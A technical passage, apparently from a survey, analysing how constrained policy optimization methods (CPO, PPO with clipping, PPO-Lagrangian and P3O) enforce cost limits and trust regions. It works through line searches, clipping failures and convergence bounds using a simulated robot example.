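CPO checks the proposed step before adopting it. If the sampled surrogate cost exceeds the limit or the sampled KL divergence exceeds the radius, it multiplies the step by a factor between 0 and 1 and checks again. The leaning robot's first proposal fails. Halving the step gives a surrogate cost of 24.3 and a KL divergence of 0.0028, which passes. Each trial needs new action probabilities for the recorded states but no new episodes. The version of ACPO in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) allows a fixed number of trials and keeps the old policy if all fail.

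The line search is the most important step for safety because it evaluates the surrogate cost and the KL divergence directly, without a Taylor approximation. It therefore catches errors from the linear cost, the quadratic KL and the conjugate gradient method. Like the after-the-fact check on the bound, it works regardless of how the proposed policy was produced. If the sampled values are accurate, Proposition 2 applies to every policy that passes, and the robot's cost return is at most 70 above the limit. Proposition 1 also requires checking that the surrogate gain in reward is not negative. The published pseudocode includes only the constraints, but this check would need no extra data.

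If we drop the matrix solve and keep the line search, the step follows $g-\nu g_C$ without the correction by $H^{-1}$. More trials would probably fail and the robot might learn more slowly, but Proposition 2 would still apply to each accepted policy. If we keep the matrix solve and drop the line search, the leaning robot adopts the policy with a surrogate cost of 25.2, which is slightly over the limit. But this example has only one weight. For a large network, no one knows the size of the Taylor error in advance, so removing the line search reduces safety more than removing the matrix solve.

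A line search can also fail to find any acceptable step. Suppose the robot is exactly at its limit and the proposed direction leaves the linear estimate of cost unchanged. If the true surrogate curves upward in that direction, even a tiny step exceeds the limit, and the robot learns nothing from the batch. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) avoids this by choosing updates from a convex set that includes making no change. Shortening an allowed step then always gives another allowed step, so a line search can improve a smooth objective without breaking the constraints. CPO's simplified problem has such a convex set, but its actual surrogate constraint generally doesn't define one.

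### Errors that pass the line search

The line search depends on estimates from the batch. Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 steps per update for their simulated humanoid, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a batch could contain as few as 50 episodes. If the speed-limited robot's cost return had a standard deviation of 15 across episodes, the standard error for that batch would be 2.1. An estimate of 25 would then be compatible with a true value of 29.

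The noise also introduces a bias, because CPO chooses the step that looks best on a batch and then tests it on the same batch. It therefore tends to favor steps whose costs the batch happens to underestimate. Testing on separate episodes would remove this bias but leave less data for both choosing and testing the step.

The line search also relies on the same advantage estimates as the solver. Achiam and colleagues found that, for the four-legged robot and the humanoid, setting $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}=1$ for the cost made the estimated cost gradient much too large, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. A value of 0.5 worked best, and 0.92 worked nearly as well. For example, suppose the speed-limited robot has a cost return of 26 and its estimated cost advantages are twice their true size. A step that seems to lower the cost return by 1 lowers it by only 0.5. The line search uses the same inflated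 advantages, so it accepts the step and the robot stays over the limit.

States missing from the batch are a separate problem. A state that the robot visits on average once in 100,000 steps is absent from about 60% of batches of 50,000 steps. All states share the network's weights, so an update can change the robot's behavior there without affecting the measured KL divergence or surrogate cost. More data would reduce this problem, but even perfect estimates would not remove the margin of 70.

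### When no step is feasible

In the simplified problem, the most that one update can lower the cost is

$$\sqrt{2\delta\,g_C^\top H^{-1}g_C}$$

For the leaning robot this is 1.41, so the simplified problem has no solution when the cost return is above 26.4. CPO then takes its recovery step, which ignores reward:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_C^\top H^{-1}g_C}}\;H^{-1}g_C$$

This is the direction that CPO's ordinary update approaches as the set of feasible steps shrinks to a point. A line search follows here too, but it can't enforce the cost limit when no policy within reach meets it. It can only require that the sampled cost falls and the KL divergence stays within the radius. Several updates may pass before Proposition 2 applies again.

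Later algorithms modify the recovery step. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* adds the reward gradient to it so that the agent does not give up all progress on its task. With several costs, lowering one can raise another, so *LOCU* searches for a direction that reduces the violations without worsening the constraints already met. It can ensure this only in the linear approximation. Tangri and Calliess first bring the mean cost under its threshold and then reduce the variance term. They state that no stage of their procedure, including the normal update, guarantees that the probability of a high-cost episode stays within its limit.

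*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) limits the average cost of the worst episodes and uses CPO's recovery rule when its approximate problem has no solution. It assumes that episode costs follow a normal distribution, drops the divergence term from its bound and linearizes what remains. A line search on the resulting formula could detect the linearization error, but not a heavy tail that the normal distribution misses.

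### A safety margin through cost shaping

Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to allow for these errors. In most of their tasks, the agent receives a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state. They added a second cost, equal to the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 steps for the simplest agent and 20 for the others, and applied the limit to the total. They estimated this probability with a small neural network, which they retrained at every iteration.

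The added cost is never negative, so a policy that meets the limit on the total also meets the original limit. If the added cost averages 0.02 per step for the speed-limited robot, a limit of 25 on the total leaves 23 for the original cost. Lowering the limit to 23 would give the same margin, but cost shaping also gives the agent a signal that it is approaching danger before it incurs the original cost. This helps when unsafe states are rare and most steps would otherwise have a cost of zero.

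The margin from cost shaping is far too small to cover the worst case. Covering an excess of 70 would take an added cost of 0.7 per step, which would put the robot over a limit of 25 even if it stood still. Cost shaping can only compensate for errors of the size that occur in practice, so its usefulness has to be determined by experiment.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earned reward for running around a large circle but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle, with no physical walls to keep it inside. In Gather, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged robot called the ant, and a humanoid with 102 state variables and 10 motor commands. All three ran Circle, and the point mass and ant also ran Gather. The experiments used five random seeds for the point mass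 and ten for the others.

CPO stayed close to the limit in all five cases, and almost exactly at it for the point mass. The comparison method, primal-dual optimization (the adaptive multiplier described earlier), usually met the limit by the end but often overshot or undershot it on the way. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. In the ant's Circle task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 stopped the ant from learning to earn any reward.

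These results support computing $\nu$ afresh at each update, since the comparison method had the same trust region and, according to Achiam and colleagues, the same line search as CPO and TRPO. TRPO has no cost limit, so the shared line search probably did not check cost. The paper does not test CPO without its line search, so the case for the line search depends on the proofs. The paper does not measure how many violations the search prevents in practice.

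In every task except Gather with the point mass, the main comparison measured the shaped cost instead of the original one. A separate experiment measured the original cost with and without shaping. CPO nearly met the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess. These results are encouraging about average costs in these simulations, but they do not establish a bound for other tasks.

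### The case against Taylor approximations

CPO's approximations are one motivation for replacing it with first-order methods. Zhang and colleagues argue that the approximations often produce infeasible updates, which waste samples and require recovery steps or backtracking. They list three sources of error: sampling, the Taylor approximations and the conjugate gradient method. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, eliminates the last two by first solving for the best action probabilities and then training the network to match them.

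Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) add in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* that CPO has no theory of how far its approximations are from the original problem. Their algorithm, CUP, improves reward first and then projects the policy back toward the safe set. They say it needs no convex approximation, but *CSPO* (2026) describes the projection as using a linearized safe set. Both descriptions can be right, because the surrogate cost is linear in the action probabilities but generally not in the network's weights.

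The criticism is correct about CPO's proposed updates, as the leaning robot shows, but it is a weaker argument about safety. If CPO measures the surrogate cost and KL divergence of each proposed update, it doesn't need a theory of the Taylor error. The remaining errors come from sampling, the critic and the change in visited states, and a first-order method has them too. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, CPO's average final cost was at or below the limit in all eight tasks.

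The complaint about wasted samples is stronger. A batch that leads to a heavily shortened step, or to a recovery step, does little to improve the reward. Avoiding the Taylor approximations could make better use of the data, and a first-order method could still keep CPO's test. FOCOPS keeps only the part that stops an update when the sampled KL divergence exceeds the radius. It does not check the new policy's surrogate cost.

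## Clipping the probability ratio

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, drops both the matrix solve and the line search. It discourages large policy changes by clipping the probability ratio in the objective, so ordinary gradient ascent is enough to train the policy.

### The clipped objective, case by case

For each recorded action with ratio $r$ and reward advantage $A$, and with the usual clip range of 0.2, PPO maximizes the average of

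$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function returns the value between 0.8 and 1.2 that is nearest to $r$. The gradient of one sample depends on the sign of the advantage and on the side of the range:

| Advantage | Ratio | Sample's contribution | What its gradient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 1.2 | $rA$ | Raises the action's probability |
| Positive | 1.2 or above | $1.2A$, a constant | Nothing |
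| Negative | Above 0.8 | $rA$ | Lowers the action's probability |
| Negative | 0.8 or below | $0.8A$, a constant | Nothing |

A good action whose ratio has fallen to 0.5 is outside the clipping range, but the minimum in the formula preserves its gradient because the policy has moved the wrong way. Without the minimum, the sample would lose its gradient and no longer help correct the mistake. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

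PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch, passing over the data several times. At the first step the new policy still equals the old one, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that this step follows the true policy gradient. The clip also doesn't limit the step's length. If the learning rate is too high, a single step can raise the robot's probability of leaning from 0.10 to 0.50. The ratio for leaning is then 5 and its gradient is zero, so the policy stays where it is.

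### What still moves a ratio outside the range

Removing a sample's gradient does not bring its ratio back into range, and other samples can move it further out. Suppose that on level ground the robot leans with probability 0.10, that leaning has a reward advantage of 0.9, and that not leaning has one of −0.1. The samples of leaning lose their gradient once the probability of leaning reaches 0.12. The ratio for not leaning is then still 0.98, so the samples of not leaning keep lowering that action's probability until it falls from 0.90 to 0.72. The robot then leans with probability 0.28, a ratio of 2.8.

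Samples from other states have the same effect because all states share the network's weights. Suppose the robot leans with probability 0.90 on slopes, and leaning is a good action there too. The ratio on slopes can't exceed 1/0.90, or about 1.11, so clipping never removes the gradient from these samples. If one weight shifts the log-odds of leaning equally in every state, then raising the probability on slopes to 0.98 also raises it on level ground from 0.10 to 0.38. The ratio on level ground is then 3.8, although every sample from level ground stopped contributing to the gradient long before.

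Wang and colleagues state the general condition. Take a sample whose ratio is already outside the range and has lost its gradient, and let $\nabla\hat L$ be the gradient of the objective over the whole batch. If

$$\langle\nabla\hat L,\ \nabla r\rangle\,A>0$$

then any sufficiently small gradient step moves the ratio further from 1. In a count over a million samples from benchmark tasks, the condition held between 25% and 45% of the time, depending on the task. Optimizers with momentum can add to the problem, because they keep applying gradients from before the clip took effect.

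### If every ratio stayed in the range

Suppose the clip worked perfectly and kept every action's ratio within 0.2 of 1 in every state. TV is half the mean of $|r-1|$, so it would be at most 0.1. With the robot's factor of 990, the cost return could then exceed the surrogate cost by at most 99. For a surrogate cost of 25, the bound would be 124, which is above the maximum possible cost return of 100.

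The usual clip range is too wide here. Reducing the margin to 2.5 would require a clip range of 0.005, which is 40 times narrower.

Keeping every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 would still be a strict condition. It would keep the KL divergence in each state at or below about 0.02, a maximum reached when half of the probability has a ratio of 1.2 and half has a ratio of 0.8. A trust region limits only the average KL divergence over states.

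### Why one sampled ratio is not enough

PPO computes ratios only for the actions that the robot took. Suppose the robot can lean, walk or sprint. The old policy chooses these with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the new policy with probabilities 0.12, 0.08 and 0.80. If the only action in the batch from this state is a lean, the recorded ratio is 1.2, which is at the edge of the clipping range. But TV is 0.72, and the KL divergence is about 1.5, or 150 times the usual radius. A robot with continuous positions and velocities almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a batch usually contains only one action per state.

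*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the clip as a limit on a single-sample estimate of TV. In a language model, each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the text so far. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, which is within the clipping range, yet TV is at least 0.19. The other tokens' total probability has risen 20-fold, but 99 samples out of 100 would be the first token, so they would not reveal this change. A rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and loses its gradient, although only about 1% of the probability has moved.

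Averaging over many samples corrects the estimate. In the example with three actions, half the mean of $|r-1|$ over the old policy's choices is exactly 0.72, so the change would be detectable in a batch with many similar states. PPO checks each sample separately instead of using this average, and all it can do is drop that sample's gradient.

Wang and colleagues prove that keeping the sampled action's ratio within the range does not bound the KL divergence. They measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the definition used so far, averaging over the old policy's actions. With three or more actions, the new policy can keep the sampled action's ratio at 1 while giving zero probability to another action that the old policy sometimes took, which makes this divergence infinite.

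A Gaussian policy can become much narrower and shift its mean so that the density at the sampled action stays the same. For example, if the old policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the sampled action is 0, a new policy with mean 0.215 and standard deviation 0.1 has a ratio of 1 at that action. The total variation distance between the two policies is about 0.80. As the new policy gets narrower still, the KL divergence goes to infinity in both directions.

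### Measured ratios and divergences

In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) reply that the improvement bound needs total variation (TV) distance, which can be small even when KL divergence is infinite. They prove that limiting the ratio of every action in every state also limits the largest TV distance. This is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, which assumes a limit only on the sampled action's ratio. But PPO doesn't enforce limits on every ratio. When Sun and colleagues trained it on a simulated four-legged robot, with a clip range of 0.1 and a learning rate that decreased to zero, the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, and they grew further with more passes over each batch. With a clip range of 0.2, Wang and colleagues recorded ratios above 4 on almost all of their tasks.

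These figures show that clipping doesn't bound the ratio, but because they are extremes, they don't show that TV was large. A single ratio of 4.48 in a batch of 2,000 samples adds less than 0.001 to the estimated average TV.

The average is what matters for the bound. Sun and colleagues prove that the change in return is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r\,A]-\frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\,|r-1|\Big)$$

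where $M$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. They present this as a new guarantee. It is CPO's Corollary 1 with half the mean of $|r-1|$ written in place of TV and with $M$ in place of the smaller worst-state advantage. Their algorithm drops the clip and stops reusing a batch when the mean of $|r-1|$ exceeds a threshold.

Something other than the clip may keep the new policy close to the old one in successful runs. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) removed the ratio clip and the clipping that PPO implementations apply to the critic's loss and the gradient. With the small learning rate from their tuned settings, the mean KL divergence stayed within a trust region throughout training, as it did for PPO.

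Garg and colleagues conclude that clipping mainly protects training from outliers. Later passes over a batch produce a few samples with very large ratios, which can dominate the gradient. For a Gaussian policy, increasing the standard deviation by 10% is enough to give the ratios a heavy-tailed distribution with an infinite sixth moment. When Garg and colleagues replaced all three forms of clipping with a robust average of gradients, performance nearly matched PPO's on simulated control tasks. On this evidence, clipping may not keep the KL divergence small if the learning rate is raised.

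### Reward improvement in the exact case

There is one setting in which the clipped objective does guarantee improvement. Suppose the advantages are exact, the old policy gives every action some probability, and the optimizer finds the best action probabilities in each state separately. Let $L_s(\pi')$ be the expected clipped objective in state $s$. The proof has three steps:

1. At the old policy every ratio is 1 and the mean advantage is zero, so $L_s(\pi)=0$.
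2. The minimum of two numbers can't exceed the first of them, so $L_s(\pi')\le\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r\,A]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A]$.
3. If $\pi'$ maximizes $L_s$, then $0=L_s(\pi)\le L_s(\pi')\le\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A]$.

The new policy's mean advantage is therefore nonnegative in every state, which by the exact identity is enough to keep the return from falling.

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, prove a more general result. They rewrite the clipped objective as the expected advantage minus a penalty:

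$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\max\big(0,\ (r-\mathrm{clip}(r,0.8,1.2))\,A\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is never negative, and both it and its gradient are zero at the old policy. They prove that, for any penalty with these properties, exact updates improve the value of every state and the policies' returns converge to the best possible return. They therefore call PPO a rigorous instance of their framework, not just an approximation of TRPO, and suggest that this helps explain PPO's success.

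The theorem also covers a penalty of zero. An algorithm that has no clip and chooses the best action in every state therefore has the same guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't come from the clip. An exact update can also move far from the old policy. On level ground in the earlier example, the clipped objective is at its maximum for any leaning probability from 0.28 to 1. An exact maximizer can therefore lean every time, which puts it at a total variation distance of 0.9 from the old policy.

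Kuba and colleagues tested their theorem on a five-action game, a line of five states and a 5-by-5 grid, with one random seed for each. The return rose as the theorem predicts. They used KL divergence, squared distance, squared TV and zero as penalties, and did not test the clip.

### Why a network can lose reward

The proof depends on being able to change the policy in one state without affecting the others. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this step as a proof by contradiction. If an exact update made the objective worse in some state, one could restore the old action probabilities in that state, keep the new ones elsewhere, and get a higher total, so the update could not have been the maximum.

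A neural network can't generally make such a substitution, because changing its weights for one state changes its behavior in others. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) notes that practical agents also use sample averages and gradient ascent instead of the exact objective. One can then expect at most an average improvement over the states the old policy visited.

An update that improves that average can still lower the return, even when every ratio is inside the clip range. Suppose the robot spends 1% of its discounted time on gravel and the rest on a firm floor. An update has a mean reward advantage of 0.02 on the floor and −0.5 on gravel. The average is 0.0148, so the surrogate predicts that the return will rise by 1.48. But the new gait puts the robot on gravel for 5% of its discounted time, so the average over the new policy's states is −0.006 and the return falls by 0.6.

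If actions didn't affect which states come next, the loss would be impossible. The change in return would equal the unclipped surrogate gain, which is never below the clipped gain, so any increase in the clipped objective would raise the return, even without an exact maximum. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly guarantees improvement whenever the clipped surrogate does not fall. Its method samples whole control sequences from a Gaussian distribution and adjusts that distribution, so the surrogate doesn't have to account for new states.

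### Why the argument does not cover a cost limit

The proof of reward improvement does not limit cost. Suppose leaning has a cost advantage of 0.3 in every state and the robot's cost return is 20. If an exact update raises the probability of leaning from 0.10 to 1 everywhere, the mean cost advantage is 0.3 in every state. The reward return rises, as the theorem guarantees, but the cost return also rises by 30, to 50.

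With the sign reversed, the same argument shows only how to keep cost from rising. A constrained algorithm should also let the robot's cost rise from 20 to its limit of 25 if that earns more reward, and the argument doesn't extend to this case. The old policy already meets the target of zero change in each state, so the optimizer can treat the states separately. When cost is allowed to rise up to a limit, all states share the allowed increase, and the optimizer has to decide how to divide it among them.

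With 5 units left, the mean cost advantage over the old policy's states may be as high as 0.05. The best solution may use the whole allowance on gravel, with a mean cost advantage of 5 there and zero on the floor. The surrogate cost is then exactly 25, but if the new policy spends 5% of its time on gravel instead of 1%, the true cost return is 45. Exact maximization doesn't prevent this, because concentrating the cost may be optimal for the averaged problem. A separate allowance of 0.05 for each state would prevent it, but one would have to check every state, as with the earlier state-by-state condition.

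### What the convergence proofs establish

Several papers prove that versions of PPO converge. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) first considers a policy with a separate entry for every state and action. It proves that the value of every state converges to the best possible value if the advantages are the true ones and every state-action pair appears in the data infinitely often. The proof again relies on improvement in each state.

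The result for neural networks is weaker. The algorithm computes target action probabilities and then trains a wide two-layer network to match them. If the approximation errors are small enough, the best policy found in $T$ updates has a return within a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ of the optimum. This bound doesn't cover the last policy, which may be much worse. In a constrained problem, the policy with the highest return may also have the highest cost.

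Huang and colleagues found that the clip range affects only the constant in front of this rate. The step size used to compute the target probabilities determines the rate itself. This fits with Garg and colleagues' finding that the policy stayed close to the old one without a clip.

Döring and colleagues analyze a version closer to the usual code, with several passes over reshuffled data. They treat each round as one true policy-gradient step followed by steps that become less accurate. The error in the gradient is at most a constant times the distance that the weights have moved since the batch was collected. From this they bound the smallest expected squared gradient over the run:

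$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta CKm}+c_1\eta^2K^2m^2+\frac{c_2\,\eta Km}{\epsilon_{\text{clip}}}+\frac{12\sigma^2}{N}+12\,T^2\Pi^2\beta^2$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap to the best return, $\eta$ the learning rate, $C$ the number of batches, $K$ the passes over each batch and $m$ the gradient steps per pass. The clip range is $\epsilon_{\text{clip}}$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The last two terms involve the sampling noise $\sigma$, the batch size $N$, the episode length $T$, a bound $\Pi$ on the gradient of the log-probabilities, and the largest bias $\beta$ in the estimated advantages.

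Training for longer removes the first term but not the last, so the bound never reaches zero if the critic stays biased. The clip range appears in a denominator, so narrowing it loosens this bound, whereas it would tighten a trust-region bound. This version of clipping also differs from standard PPO in that it drops every sample whose ratio falls outside the range, whatever the sign of its advantage.

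A small gradient means the policy is near a point where small changes no longer help, but that point may not be the best policy. Döring and colleagues describe their constants as huge and offer the result as an aid to understanding. Neither their proof nor that of Huang and colleagues includes a cost or limits the loss from a single update.

### Bounds for long sequences

Language models make the weakness of these bounds easier to see, because one response can contain thousands of actions. There is usually no discount, so the number of tokens $T$ replaces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the classical bound for responses of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at every token. The bound allows the surrogate's error to be as large as 1,677, although the reward never exceeds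 1.

They derive tighter bounds, the best of which reduces this figure to 35 when only the limit per token is known. It falls to 8.2 if the expected total KL divergence over a response is also known to be at most 0.01, and to 4.1 if TV is also known to be small. All three figures are still above 1, so they rule out nothing. One of their bounds can be much smaller if the policies differ at only a few tokens. Qi and colleagues derive a simpler bound, which limits the error to four times the sum of the average TV at each token. For 4,096 tokens, this bound is informative only if the average TV per token is below about 0.00006. A clip range of 0.2 would allow an average TV of 0.1 per token, even if PPO enforced it for every token.

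All the bounds that Li and colleagues combine depend on the largest divergence at any token. A limit on the average divergence doesn't control that maximum, just as it doesn't control the robot's behavior in rarely visited states. They add that dropping the gradients of outlying tokens leaves the policies as far apart as before. They instead drop the whole response if any token exceeds a KL threshold. This also changes only which data the optimizer uses, so one still has to verify that the updated policy is close to the old one.

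In large-scale training, the ratios also don't all start at 1. Developers often generate responses with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences make the two assign different probabilities to the same token. If the first program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the second gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900 before any update. If that token has a negative advantage, the minimum in PPO's objective selects the unclipped term, so the full gradient remains and one numerical error can dominate the step.

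### Replacing the fixed range

Wang and colleagues make two changes to PPO. They reverse the slope of the objective outside the clipping range, so samples there pull the policy back. They also apply this reversal when the KL divergence in a state exceeds a threshold, whatever the sampled action's ratio. They claim that the resulting method guarantees improvement, but the bound behind the claim uses the largest KL divergence over all states, which can't be measured from a batch.

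The clip range can also depend on the action's probability. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, calculate the largest and smallest ratios an action can have when the KL divergence in its state is within a given radius. With a radius of 0.01, the upper limit is about 3.1 for an action whose probability under the old policy is 0.01, 1.48 for a probability of 0.10, and 1.04 for 0.90. PPO's fixed range is therefore too narrow for rare actions and too wide for common ones.

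Their algorithm uses only the half of this result that widens the range for rare actions, so that the agent explores more. It never makes the range narrower than PPO's, so an action with a probability of 0.90 can still fall to 0.72. That is a KL divergence of about 0.1, or ten times the radius. The narrower limits on common actions would matter more for safety. *BandPO* (2026) derives similar ranges for language models from a whole family of divergences. These ranges still apply only to the sampled action, so the lean with a ratio of 1.2 in the earlier example would pass.

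Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence. Their simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. It detects the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 but would measure only 0.02 for the lean, where the total variation distance is 0.72. A second version also compares the most probable tokens, and with only three actions it would measure the full difference.

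*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) penalizes the variance of the ratio instead. The paper justifies this with an approximation for policies that are close together, but an exact inequality also bounds TV. The mean of $|r-1|$ is at most the square root of the variance, so the average TV is at most half that square root. If the variance over the old policy's states and actions is at most 0.02, the average TV is at most 0.071, the same bound as for a KL radius of 0.01. The robot's cost return could then exceed its surrogate cost by at most 70, as under CPO. A penalty doesn't ensure that the variance stays below 0.02, so one would have to measure it after each update.

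## Clipped cost terms with multipliers and penalties

PPO's clipped objective contains no cost, so a constrained version must add a cost term. PPO-Lagrangian penalizes cost with an adjustable weight, the multiplier $\nu$. A later algorithm, P3O, adds a penalty that applies only when the estimated cost is over the limit. Both clip the probability ratio, but they apply the clip to different quantities. Of the two losses, only P3O's can be used to verify that the new policy's surrogate cost is under the limit.

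### One clip for reward and cost together

OmniSafe, a public library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has a version of PPO-Lagrangian that merges the two advantages of each recorded action into one number:

$$A_\nu=\frac{A-\nu A_C}{1+\nu}$$

The PPO loss in OmniSafe takes one advantage per action, so the clip acts on the combined reward and cost advantage. Dividing by $1+\nu$ keeps this combined advantage from growing with the multiplier $\nu$. At $\nu=3$, reward has a weight of 1/4 and cost a weight of 3/4. OmniSafe updates $\nu$ from the mean cost of the latest episodes before it updates the policy, so $\nu$ stays fixed during the policy update.

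The clipped objective is zero at the old policy and never exceeds the average of $r\,A_\nu$. If an update leaves it at zero or above, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,A]\ \ge\ \nu\,\mathbb{E}[r\,A_C]$$

The surrogate gain in reward is therefore at least $\nu$ times the surrogate rise in cost, but neither is bounded separately. At $\nu=0.5$, an update may raise the surrogate reward by 30 and the surrogate cost by 40, or lower the surrogate reward by 10 if the surrogate cost falls by at least 20.

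The clip can also have no effect. Suppose in every state the robot leans with probability 0.10, and leaning has a reward advantage of 0.9 and a cost advantage of 0.3. Not leaning then has advantages of −0.1 and about −0.033. At $\nu=3$, the combined advantage of both actions is zero, so the objective is zero for any probability of leaning. Raising that probability to 0.50 adds 13.3 to the surrogate cost and 40 to the surrogate reward without changing the loss. Sampling noise or an optimizer's momentum could move the policy this far.

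Combined advantages near zero are normal late in training, because once a policy is optimal for a given multiplier, every action it still uses has a combined advantage of zero. The objective is then least sensitive to the actions that trade reward for cost.

Clipping the reward and cost terms separately gives different gradients from clipping their combination. Take an action with a reward advantage of 1, a cost advantage of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.5, with $\nu = 1$. The combined advantage is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, which is positive, so the clip removes the action's gradient. With separate clips, the reward term is constant above a ratio of 1.2, but the cost term still has a gradient, which lowers the ratio until it is back at 1.2. *CSPO*, a multiplier method, clips the terms separately. It also adds a squared penalty on the excess cost, so the effective weight on the cost rises as soon as the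 estimated cost passes the limit, before $\nu$ adjusts.

With the combined advantage, the limit $b$ affects the loss only through $\nu$. If the robot's cost return is 24.9 and $\nu$ is zero, the loss is the same as PPO's and an update can take the cost well past 25. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier can lead to low reward, and smaller ones can lead to violations. Even if $\nu$ converges over many updates, the method doesn't bound the policy's cost after any single update.

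### P3O puts the limit into the loss

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, clip the cost separately and compare it with the limit inside the loss. Their clipped cost term is

$$L_C=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(r\,A_C,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,0.8,1.2)\,A_C\big)\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big)$$

P3O maximizes PPO's clipped reward objective minus $\kappa\max(0,L_C)$, where $\kappa$ is the penalty factor. With several costs, each has its own penalty. The factor $1-\gamma$ converts returns to per-step averages, so each unit over the limit adds 0.01 to $L_C$. If the robot's cost return is 20, $L_C$ starts at −0.05, and the loss equals PPO's until the estimated cost rises by 5.

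PPO takes the smaller of two values for reward, and P3O takes the larger of two values for cost. The effect on a single recorded action is as follows:

| Cost advantage | Ratio | True value of $r\,A_C$ | Value P3O counts | Effect of the penalty when $L_C>0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Lowers the action's probability |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 | None |
| −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.45 | −0.36 | None |
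| −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 | Raises the action's probability |

P3O counts every increase in cost in full but gives only limited credit for a decrease. The larger of two numbers is never below the first, so the clipped average is at least $\mathbb{E}[r\,A_C]$. If $L_C\le0$, it follows that

$$J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[r\,A_C]\le b$$

This is the surrogate constraint that CPO's line search checks. The implication holds however large the ratios become, and also when both sides are averages over a batch. If the KL divergence is also at most 0.01, Proposition 2 applies and the robot's cost return is at most 95. The clip therefore ensures that P3O meets one of the proposition's two premises, provided that the update ends with $L_C\le0$ and the estimates are accurate.

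The penalty doesn't ensure that the update ends with $L_C$ at or below zero. The cost gradient has a weight of $\kappa$ (20 in the experiments of Zhang, Shen and colleagues) when $L_C$ is slightly above zero, but this weight drops to zero when $L_C$ is slightly below. Gradient steps can therefore cross the boundary repeatedly, and the last one may leave $L_C$ above zero. A simple remedy is to compute $L_C$ after each step and keep the last policy for which it was zero or less. Such a policy always exists if the robot was under the limit at the start of the update, because the old policy qualifies.

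### How far one update can lower the clipped cost

The limited credit for cost reductions matters when the robot is already over the limit. For an action with a positive cost advantage, the clipped ratio is at least 0.8, so P3O counts at least $0.8\,A_C$. For an action with a negative cost advantage, the clipped ratio is at most 1.2, so P3O counts at least $1.2\,A_C$. Both cases give

$$\max\big(r\,A_C,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,0.8,1.2)\,A_C\big)\ \ge\ A_C-0.2\,|A_C|$$

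At the old policy, every ratio is 1 and the left side equals $A_C$. Averaging over the batch shows that one update can lower $L_C$ by at most the clip range times the mean absolute cost advantage.

Suppose the robot's cost return is 35, which is 10 over the limit, so $L_C$ starts at 0.1. If the mean of $|A_C|$ is 0.3, $L_C$ can fall by at most $0.2\times0.3=0.06$. The penalty term therefore cannot go below 0.04 in this update, however large $\kappa$ is. It can reach zero only if the starting cost return is 31 or less.

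The unclipped surrogate cost can fall further than the clipped one. Suppose two actions are equally likely and have cost advantages of 0.3 and −0.3. Reducing the probability of the costly action from 0.50 to 0.33 lowers the surrogate cost from 35 to the limit of 25. The ratios are then 0.67 and 1.33, so both samples fall outside the clip range and contribute no gradient, but $L_C$ is still 0.04. A positive $L_C$ therefore doesn't prove that the surrogate cost is over the limit. However, this policy change has a KL divergence of about 0.057, and within a radius of 0.01 the surrogate cost could fall by only about 4.2.

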